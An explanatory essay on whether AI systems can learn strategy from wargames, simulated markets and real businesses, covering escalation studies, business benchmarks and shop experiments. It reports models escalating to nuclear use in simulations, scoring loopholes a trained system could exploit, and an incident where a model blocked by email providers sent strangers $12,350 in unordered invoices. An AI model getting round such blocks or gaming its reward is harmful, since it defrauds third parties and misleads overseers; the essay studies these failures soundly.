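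Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise costing about $250 million, shows how organisers can fail to learn from a wargame. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then launched a simulated attack on the American fleet with missiles and small boats. By the usual account, he sank 16 ships. The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper later gave up his command, complaining that new restrictions had scripted the result.

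The organisers had a reason to restart, because the thousands of troops they had assembled still had other things to practise. Reinforcement learning also restarts after every defeat, but the system learns from the defeat, and the opponent can try the same attack again. If the organisers remove the attack that worked, the losing side wrongly learns that its original plan was sound.

In "The Epistemology of War Gaming" (2006), Robert Rubel of the Naval War College treats a game's results as indications at best, and their value depends on how well the game represents the real conflict. A game can reveal a danger nobody had considered, but it can't prove that a plan will work. By that standard, Van Riper's attack was valuable even if the simulation had exaggerated the damage, because it gave the navy a reason to study small boats more closely.

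Wargames can also teach badly. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, rigid teaching games can simplify a conflict until it no longer resembles reality, and students can spend more effort on the rules than on strategy. Such games had produced mixed results in the college's course on China, and in the 2025–26 academic year a few seminars tried a simpler game in which language models sped up adjudication.

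In a business wargame, managers play their own firm, its rivals and sometimes its customers for a day or two. Most published evidence that these games work consists of success stories, often from consultants who run them. Researchers have studied computer simulation games more carefully. In 2011, the psychologist Traci Sitzmann combined studies covering 6,476 trainees and found that those who used simulation games scored 14% higher than comparison groups on knowledge of how to do a task, and 11% higher on factual knowledge. But she also found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and trainees learned less from the games than from other instruction that kept them active. The tests measured what trainees knew after a course, not whether they later made better strategic decisions.

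### Role-play as a way to predict opponents

The strongest evidence for game-like methods concerns forecasting. In 2002, Kesten Green asked people to predict decisions in six real conflicts whose descriptions he had disguised. Some used unaided judgement. Others role-played the parties and negotiated, and Green treated the decision they reached as a forecast. Twenty-one game theorists also made predictions.

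| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

The role-players were mostly students, so their advantage didn't come from expertise. Acting out a conflict also worked better than just imagining each side's point of view. In 2011, Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked people to think through each party's position in nine conflicts before making a prediction. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Interaction probably helps because each side has to respond to offers and refusals that a single person wouldn't think of.

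Green could check the forecasts in his test against real outcomes, because each conflict had ended in a known decision. The test also needed no umpire, because the players' own decision was the forecast. However, it covered only a handful of conflicts, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions.

### What language models do in wargames

If language models could replace the students, it would be practical to repeat role-play thousands of times. Researchers have mostly studied how aggressively models play, rather than how well the models' choices predict real decisions.

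*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in a wargame. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Fixed formulas changed each country's military strength and economy, and GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. All five are now long out of date. The scoring measured only how far countries escalated, not whether they achieved their goals, so it can't show which model was the best strategist.

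In another early study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Three models played the same game, with 80 simulated teams for each set of instructions. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. Making the simulated players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect, and the simulated players' discussions were unrealistically harmonious. If disagreement makes role-play accurate, these models were poor substitutes for Green's students.

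Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best action, and a team's first move didn't affect the situation it faced before its second. The results therefore show how closely the models resembled experts, not how well the models planned.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer contest. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Panda and Reddie report tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Payne's figures for individual models are lower, at 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. The two sets of figures are compatible because a game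 counts if either side uses a weapon.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of the eight that had a deadline. The deadlines may have made it more aggressive, but those games also had different scenarios.

Panda and Reddie object that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data about models rather than about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, since the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and deterrence much more than backing down. The first objection limits what governments can learn about human crises from Payne's games. It matters less here, because the question is whether the models themselves have strategic skill.

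An experiment by League and Dawson, published by War on the Rocks in September 2026, raises a stronger doubt about the models, which played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Once Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms, the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each case only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu as in Payne's games, so the experiment can't show whether that difference, the objectives or something else explains the different results.

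A model's choices can also change with the language of the prompt, which has no bearing on the right move in a crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of history and asked each for the final move, varying only the prompt's language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

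Payne's games contain some evidence of skill. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000. Claude also announced its intentions accurately when the stakes were low, then often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. But in a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning when it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that Payne used smaller or older models rather than the best available. Today's strongest models might therefore do better.

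### Training in military simulators

None of these studies trained the models on the results of their games. Reinforcement learning in military simulators does. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which proposes an AI system for evaluating tactical plans, describes the likely rewards as control of terrain, destruction of enemy forces and preservation of one's own. A simple version would be

*R* = *w*₁ × terrain held + *w*₂ × enemy losses − *w*₃ × own losses

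The designer chooses how many points each outcome is worth before training starts. If a hill adds 10 points and each soldier lost subtracts 1, the system will give up to nine soldiers for the hill. A general would first ask whether holding the hill brings the war closer to an end. The system can learn in the simulator how to take the hill efficiently, but the designer has already decided the strategic question of how much the hill is worth.

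The rules of combat also influence what a system learns. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which the choice of combat model affected the agents' training on a small, featureless map. Some developers combine reinforcement learning with scripted agents, as *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) does in combat simulations.

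Military simulators can run the same battle many times, so they can supply enough training episodes for tactical problems that their rules describe well. According to *IFPV* (2026), a study of automated operational planning, traditional simulators handle unfamiliar tactics and intelligent opponents poorly because people have to write the rules and behaviour in advance. Language models can judge moves that no rule covers, but without an accurate simulation they may only be judging whether a plan sounds plausible.

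Combining several checks doesn't necessarily prevent bad plans from scoring well. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) evaluates military plans on 50 artificial cases with a quality score, a rubric based on military doctrine and a wargame check. It warns that all three may reward plans that experts would reject.

### Strategy, or the umpire's beliefs?

Suppose an army can cross a river under fire or march around it. In reality, crossing would succeed 30% of the time and marching around 50%. The umpire, who admires boldness, believes the chances are 60% and 40%, and rolls dice accordingly. After ten games a system might still be undecided, but after ten million it will reliably cross the river. If *p*(*a*) is the real chance that action *a* succeeds and *u*(*a*) is the chance the umpire gives it, training finds the action with the highest *u*. The system loses

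max_*a* *p*(*a*) − *p*(*a*_*u*)

where *a*_*u* is the umpire's favourite action. Here the loss is 20 percentage points, and more training makes it more certain.

The inconsistency that Epstein measured is a smaller problem, because random changes in rulings average out over many games, whereas a consistent bias remains. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which you can't detect by weighing the same steak a hundred times. Using many umpires removes only the errors they don't share, and umpires from the same military college may have learned the same doctrine.

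The system could still learn strategy if the umpire knew more than the players. A good umpire might teach it to protect its supplies or to expect a counter-attack, just as a panel of excellent strategists could train a system to about the panel's level. Someone could also check rulings about supplies or missile ranges against real exercises. But nobody can check a ruling about how a government would respond to a limited nuclear strike, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war. In Payne's game, all-out nuclear war sometimes came from a rule that simulated accidents. In one match, GPT-5.2 chose a large but limited nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into an all-out strike that destroyed Gemini's country. If Payne had trained the models on their wins, GPT-5.2 would have learned to repeat a choice that an accident had made decisive.

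*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies the games partly by how much creativity they allow players and adjudicators. A player can't try something new unless the adjudicator can improvise a result. In training, strict rules give consistent rewards but cover few of the moves that matter in strategy. Free adjudication covers those moves, but the reward then depends on the adjudicator's opinion.

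A system could be trained to forecast its opponent's orders, as a director might forecast her rival's decisions. This would avoid part of the dilemma, because the forecasts can be scored against the actual orders without an umpire. Payne's models already made such predictions every turn. If the opponents were people, a system could learn from the scores how people behave in a conflict, and Green's results suggest that role-players often make the same choices as the real parties. But games with human players are slow, and a system could learn to predict the enemy's orders without learning whether to cross the river.

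## Can simulated companies and societies serve as training grounds?

A simulated company doesn't need an umpire because a program calculates what each decision earns, and the final bank balance serves as the score. Developers can restart the company as often as they like, so a system can make repeated attempts, which the coffee-machine firm doesn't allow. But the system learns how simulated customers and rivals behave, and real ones may behave differently.

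### Inside CEO-Bench

In *CEO-Bench*, a language model spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company holds on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Each week the model can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity, answer complaints and negotiate with large clients.

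The market has 26 groups of customers. If customer *i* perceives the product's quality as *Q*_i, and the lowest quality they accept at price *C* is *q*_i(*C*), they subscribe when

*Q*_i ≥ *q*_i(*C*)

Customers demand higher quality when the price is higher. At each bill, they again compare the quality on offer with the quality they demand, and cancel if no plan is good enough. The model is never shown either number, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network.

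Mistakes take weeks to show. Cutting customer support saves money today, but unresolved complaints make the product seem worse, some customers cancel at their next bill, and the company's damaged reputation makes all later advertising less effective. Good investments are also slow to pay off. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million. A system rewarded for its cash after a month would have learned to avoid that strategy.

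NovaMind's rival is a formula that occasionally raises the quality customers expect, partly by matching a share of NovaMind's own general improvements. Improvements aimed at a single group of customers are harder for it to match. The rival puts pressure on the player, since the simulation became much easier when the designers removed it, but it can't plan a price war or lobby for a new law.

Only three of the 16 models tested finished with more than a million dollars in any of their three runs. A fixed rule that set prices once and sold to one group of customers finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. But the comparison favours the rule, because the designers picked it as the best of 24 versions in the same simulated world they used for the test. The rule also bought advertising using a table of each channel's effectiveness, which the models couldn't see. The result shows that a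 simple policy can do well in this market, but not that the models would lose to a simple policy that had the same information as them.

The score also leaves out what the company is worth on the last day. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420 but still came second among the models, with $11.3 million. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run and came third. A buyer would pay more for a company that still had customers. A system trained on this score could learn to build a business, stop investing and collect the cash.

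### Comparing models with simple rules

Other simulators use different businesses and opponents. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a vending machine and bargains with suppliers played by language models. Vending-Bench 2 extends this to a full year, and Vending-Bench Arena makes several models compete in one market. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket, and *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up where some clients conceal how much work they want. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), built at Alibaba, simulates a shop that trades across borders, while *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model run up to four online shops at once. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies with different managers into one market.

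| Test | Simulated time | Others who respond | Compared with | Result of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Suppliers played by language models | Starting balance of $500 | About $5,700 (Claude Fable 5, average) |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | One rival, set by a formula | Fixed rule: $15.8 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best run) |
| RetailBench | 180 days | Suppliers and shoppers that follow rules | Policy that reads hidden data: 131,510 | 24,351 (GPT-5.5, best run) |
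| YC-Bench | 1 year | Clients, about a third of them dishonest | Rule that always takes the best-paid job | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) |
| Business Arena | Many daily turns | Rival sellers that change their prices | Best expert-written strategy: over twice the best model's average | $188,488 (best average) |
| E-Commerce Bench | 1 year | Suppliers that follow rules, about a quarter of them fraudulent | Starting stake of ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,425 (GPT-5.6 Sol, average) |
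| CEO Arena | 500 days | Seven other companies | Fixed rule: loss of $47,300 | Gain of $116,940 (GPT-6 Astra, average) |

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money fourteenfold in E-Commerce Bench, but a generous market could make that easy. A fixed rule is a better standard than the starting money, because a manager who adapts should be able to beat one who doesn't. A policy with privileged information shows roughly how much money was available. In RetailBench, such a policy finished with 131,510, while GPT-5.5 finished with less than its starting budget of 30,000. But the policy could read each supplier's quality, which the models had to infer from returned goods and reviews, so the gap reflects both poor decisions and missing information.

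Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by writing strategies that use only the information available to the models. Their best strategy keeps a running estimate of demand from sales and uses it to set prices, advertising and new orders. It earned more than twice as much as the best model, although its writers knew what kind of market they had built.

CEO Arena comes closest to testing strategy, because the other companies' managers also plan and adapt. Yan and colleagues replaced one model at a time with a fixed rule, kept the other seven managers, and reran the same simulated economy, a comparison that a real firm never gets. GPT-6 Astra's company did $116,360 better than it did under the rule, and the other seven together did $350,330 better. GPT-5.6 Sol's company did $131,550 better than under the rule, but the other seven together did $221,220 worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that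 Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales.

The fixed rule still beat five of the eight models in CEO Arena. The models' effects on each other were also noisy, and only four of the 56 pairwise effects were fairly stable when Yan and colleagues repeated the runs. A system learning from these markets would need many episodes to find out which of its moves worked against which rival.

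Models often fail in these simulations even when they have worked out what to do. In YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct test of whether its staff could finish a job on time and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without checking any of them. Grok 4.20 failed in a similar way, He and colleagues found. It noted that it had a month's money left but kept accepting work from a client whose jobs had always failed. Both models are now out of date, but a larger study found the same weakness in newer ones.

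### Training on a simulated wholesaler

The models in these tests had learned their skills elsewhere, but a training ground has to improve the system that uses it. Language models make each attempt expensive. Claude Fable 5's best run of CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees, so a thousand such runs would cost about $265,000. By comparison, Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego for a few thousand dollars.

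Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, tested and trained models in SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler of fresh produce. For 90 days, the model buys stock and serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model relies on its notes and the company's records. When stock runs short, it can deliver less than a customer ordered or fill the order by buying the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

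Each of six businesses comes in three versions that look identical on the first day. In the normal version, short deliveries don't affect later orders. In the second, customers who receive too little gradually order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce their orders by two-thirds. The third adds a supplier that becomes unreliable on day 21.

A fixed buying rule that ordered enough to cover recent demand, the delivery time and a small buffer earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. Only three of 16 frontier models earned more over 859 scored quarters, led by GPT-6 Astra with $7,749. A scripted expert that used only information visible to the models earned $10,795, so Astra closed about 30% of the gap between the fixed rule and the expert.

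The models often identified a problem and then failed to act on it. Of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount in 107. Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, then let it run out on nine of the next ten days. When Bansal and colleagues replayed episodes and placed the restocking orders that a model had noted it should make but hadn't, quarterly value rose by 1.3–2.7% of sales.

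The same thing happened with lost customers. In 323 quarters where shortfalls drove customers away, the models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries 69 times. In only 12 of those cases did they then protect all six customers within three days. The figure of 12 somewhat overstates the failure, because a model that had protected its customers from the start had nothing to correct. Astra, for example, already covered 93.5% of customers' orders by day 14.

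Bansal and colleagues then tried to train open models from the Qwen family. Rewarding good decisions about restocking a single product raised the score on those decisions but lowered profit over the full quarter, because products share delivery fees and cash. A model trained to imitate 44 of the best runs by frontier models broke down before the end in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the run it started from, perhaps because the public records left out the reasoning behind each action.

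The third method started from the middle of old runs. The software replayed a frontier model's quarter up to a morning between days 60 and 85, and the new model, Qwen3.8-27B, finished it four times. An attempt earned a reward *R* of 1 if it made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. With *m* as the average reward of the four attempts, each one's advantage was

*A* = (*R* − *m*) / *m*

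If one of the four attempts from a starting point succeeded, it got +3 and the other three got −1. Training used only 64 attempts, from 16 starting points. At half of the starting points, all four attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the model on a business that it hadn't trained on, giving the trained and untrained versions the same instructions.

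| 12 quarters for each version | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter the model withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Training barely changed what the model understood, but it made the model keep its commitments to customers more consistently. The $1,489 gain in profit is uncertain, with a standard error of $1,133 and a 95% interval from about −$700 to +$3,700. If quarters vary this much, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 55 quarters per version. In an earlier test on another business, the trained version appeared to earn more only because one of the untrained version's quarters broke down and received a large penalty. Among completed quarters, the untrained version earned $859 more.

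People also supplied much of the strategy. Bansal and colleagues studied records from the training businesses and wrote rules into the instructions, such as protecting every customer from the first day. In the earlier test, better instructions turned the untrained model's $8,599 loss into a $1,216 gain, although part of the improvement came from fewer breakdowns.

One of their rules probably backfired in the final test, even though the same program ran both that business and the earlier one. The rule limited stock to what would sell before prices were marked down. Low stocks were safe in the earlier business because another supplier could deliver within a day, but in the final one the reliable alternatives took two days. The trained model kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190.

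### Simulated societies

A strategist also has to deal with voters, neighbours and allies. Researchers have built simulated societies in which many language-model agents talk to one another. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a small virtual town. Each agent recorded what it observed, retrieved memories that seemed relevant, drew general conclusions from them and planned its day. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, twelve others heard about it and five came. YC-Bench drew on the design of these agents for the notes that its models keep.

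Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) scaled this up to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised jobs and voted on tax rules. Concordia, a toolkit from Google DeepMind, lets agents attempt anything they can describe, and a game master, usually a language model, decides what happens, like the umpire of a wargame.

These societies can supply some exact scores, because a program can count how many agents heard about a party, paid a tax or voted for a candidate. In a 2024 contest built on Concordia, agents earned points in scenarios such as haggling and agreeing on which pub to visit. A system could train on such scores, but it would learn what works on these agents, which may not work on people.

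Park and colleagues evaluated their simulated town by asking 100 people to rank agents' answers to interview questions by believability. The full agents beat both versions without some kinds of memory and paid workers who played the same characters. But believability depends on what the judges expect people to do, and these judges had no real town to compare with the simulated one. A novelist can write a believable price war without knowing whether real shoppers would change brands.

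Measuring a simulation's accuracy requires comparing it with real people. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an agent from each interview. On a standard social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence that agents can reproduce opinions when they have detailed information about a person, but not that they can predict how a supermarket's buyer will react to a threat. Kesten Green's disguised conflicts would be a better test of that kind of prediction.

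### How simulated markets mislead

Even a simulated market built on real data needs some invented parts. Zhang and colleagues based their supermarket on real sales records, and Fan and colleagues took products and suppliers from Alibaba's own platforms. Sales records show what people bought at the prices shops charged, but a strategist often needs to know what would happen at a price nobody has tried.

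Suppose a coffee machine costs 60 to make, and records show that 10,000 sell each year at a price of 120. Demand is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the price and *e* measures how strongly shoppers respond to it. In reality *e* is 2, but the simulator's designers guess 3. Both values fit the records perfectly. Entering the market costs 620,000 a year.

In the simulator, cutting the price to 90 raises sales to about 23,700 and produces a profit of 91,000. In reality, sales rise only to about 17,800 and the firm loses 87,000. Even at the best real price, which is still 120, it loses 20,000. A system trained in the simulator would therefore enter a market it should stay out of.

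Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade. The agent who planned the party in Park's town rarely refused her neighbours' suggestions, and eventually adopted their interests. *CEO-Bench* criticises Vending-Bench because its language-model suppliers can reward unrealistic promises. A system trained with such suppliers could learn to make promises it can't keep. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using fixed rules to decide every price and concession, and a language model only to put the decision into words. This stops empty promises from working, but it probably also leaves little room for honest persuasion.

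Designers can fix some flaws in the scoring once they notice them. Bansal and colleagues deduct money at the end of the quarter if earlier shortfalls have reduced customers' future orders, so a model can't gain by neglecting customers in the last weeks. Pan and colleagues test whether neglecting or misusing each part of their market pays better than using it as intended. They also prevent the model from accessing the simulator's code and hidden data. But these checks find only exploits that somebody thought to test, and a system in training may try far more strategies than the designers did.

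Missing actions are harder to fix. The simulation reduces NovaMind's product to a single number for quality, so the model can't invent a new one. It also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. Zhang and colleagues describe RetailBench as a stress test for models, not a way to forecast a real shop's finances.

### Could many inaccurate simulators teach good habits?

A system may be able to learn from many varied simulations instead of one accurate one. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block using only simulations in which friction, weight and other physical properties varied from one attempt to the next. None of the simulations was exact, but the hand also worked in reality, because it had learned movements that succeeded under many conditions. Developers could likewise vary how strongly shoppers respond to prices, how long deliveries take and how quickly rivals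 copy a product. A system couldn't rely on any one of these values, so it might learn to test a price cut in one town before making it everywhere.

Some habits could be useful in almost any business, such as acting on one's own forecasts, keeping enough cash for a bad month and checking later whether a decision worked. The wholesaler study offers some support for this, since the trained model kept its commitments better in a business it hadn't seen. These habits also address a weakness seen in several of the simulators, where models identify the right action but don't take it.

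Engineers know which physical properties matter for the robot hand and roughly how far they can vary, but nobody has a similar list of the ways a business rival might respond. Varying the simulators also can't correct an error they all share, such as having rivals that never lobby for a new safety standard.

An experiment could measure how much variety in training helps. Developers would give three copies of a model the same amount of training, one in many business simulators, one in a single business simulator, and one on long programming tasks with no market. They would then test all three in a simulator written by another team, with unfamiliar rules and rivals that plan. Bansal and colleagues' final test was easier because the new business followed the same rules as the training businesses.

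If the first copy won, it would have learned something from variety that carries over between simulated markets. To test whether this also carries over to real markets, the developers would have to assign the three copies at random to comparable real shops. If the first copy's lead disappeared in the real shops, that copy had probably learned assumptions that simulator designers share. If the lead remained, developers could train at least some strategic habits in simulation without waiting years for results, though results from small shops would still be weak evidence about decisions as large as entering a foreign market.

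## Can AI systems learn strategy by running real businesses and projects?

A system that learned from running a real shop wouldn't pick up a simulator designer's mistaken assumptions, because its results would come from real customers. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems will become good at most tasks only through this kind of practice. He thinks a system that automated AI research without practice outside the data centre would earn ever higher test scores while its skill at most real tasks stalled, so he rejects the expectation that it would soon outdo people at everything else.

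### Must broad competence wait for deployment?

Reed claims that nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them. AI abilities are very uneven, and he thinks this is because the systems have had more chance to practise some tasks than others. He cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one observed failure. If reinforcement learning generalised well, developers wouldn't have to fix failures one at a time.

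But practice at one task can improve performance at another. Four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games. This is some evidence against a strict version of his claim, although OpenAI could have trained it on similar puzzles. A reader of the essay also pointed to grokking, in which a network does badly on new cases for a long time and then improves abruptly, so slow generalisation so far doesn't rule out a jump later.

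Reed argues that AI companies lack the data for this practice. Their training text contains plenty of advice about running companies, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the exception, because the code people leave online is the work itself. He adds that learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples.

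Some examples usually exist, though, because firms keep emails, contracts, order logs and minutes. Reed himself expects the owners of such records to gain bargaining power over AI companies. A shortage of records also matters much less if developers can generate their own. AlphaZero, for example, learned without any human games because it had a simulator.

Reed gives two reasons why they can't. One is that a system needs ground truth to measure whether it is improving. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they buy, so nobody knows what they will pay for a product before it goes on sale. Even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't contain that information.

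This shows that a simulated market can't be exact, but practising in one may still be useful. A system doesn't need to know in advance what shoppers will pay if it has learned to find out cheaply. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game in which his careful plans fail within minutes. But the game has fixed rules, so a program could play it millions of times, although it would face the same problems with alliances as in Diplomacy. Reed's plans fail largely because he rarely plays, which supports his claim about practice more than his claim about simulation.

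Reed concludes that AI systems won't become broadly competent until companies deploy them throughout the economy. A system that learned very quickly on the job might need little of this experience. Reed replies that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing methods on real and varied problems. But they could compare methods on thousands of unfamiliar games and simulated businesses. The method that learned fastest there might not be the fastest in a real market, so a system may still need real experience, though perhaps less than Reed thinks.

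Learning through deployment also need not take long. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a system learn different jobs across the economy and pool what they learn. Like Reed, he thinks the skills come from real work, but a million copies could do a lot of work in a year.

### What happened when models ran real shops

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests but missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss.

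One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but began offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. It could remember past experience only by writing notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Anthropic mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions as something to try later.

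The shop then did much better without such training. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase largely eliminated loss-making weeks, while the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic switched to newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite this agent.

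Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The engineers did much of the learning by studying the failures and changing the tools and instructions.

Since April 2025, the non-profit Sage has run the AI Village, an experiment in which several models each have a computer and talk in a shared chat. In their first month they raised about $2,000 for charity, and they later organised an event in a San Francisco park that about two dozen people attended. Spectators could advise the models, and the project's publicity helped them find donors and guests.

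Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped with the lease and permits, and that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

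The shop, Andon Market, has not made a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports that it had lost $62,000 after four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites SFGate's report that $60,000 of the $100,000 remained after five months, which would mean a loss of $40,000.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after that, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote down a rule in the simulator YC-Bench and broke it on the next turn, so the simulation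 was realistic about at least this weakness.

Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm. Two articles give opposite accounts of its opening weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of more than $4,000 in 14 days, including $952 from a customer who bought 300 coffees to give away. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a business heading for failure, with $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget spent, partly on setting up the café.

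Some of the spending was wasted. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee thought it kept over-ordering because earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could see.

The worst conduct came in a much shorter trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible, starting immediately. In 72 hours the models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. When email providers blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

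| Operation | Time | Money | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Early 2025 | Lost money | Restocking and wholesale supply |
| Project Vend, phase two | Several months in 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Purchases, deliveries and rescue from bad deals |
| AI Village, first project | One month | About $2,000 for charity | Advice from spectators |
| Andon Market | Since April 2026 | $40,000 to $62,000 down after four to five months | Lease, permits, shop work and staff discipline |
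| Stockholm café | Since April 2026 | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by May | Cooking and serving |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses | 72 hours | $360 spent, plus about $2,800 in model fees | Stopping the spam and invoices |

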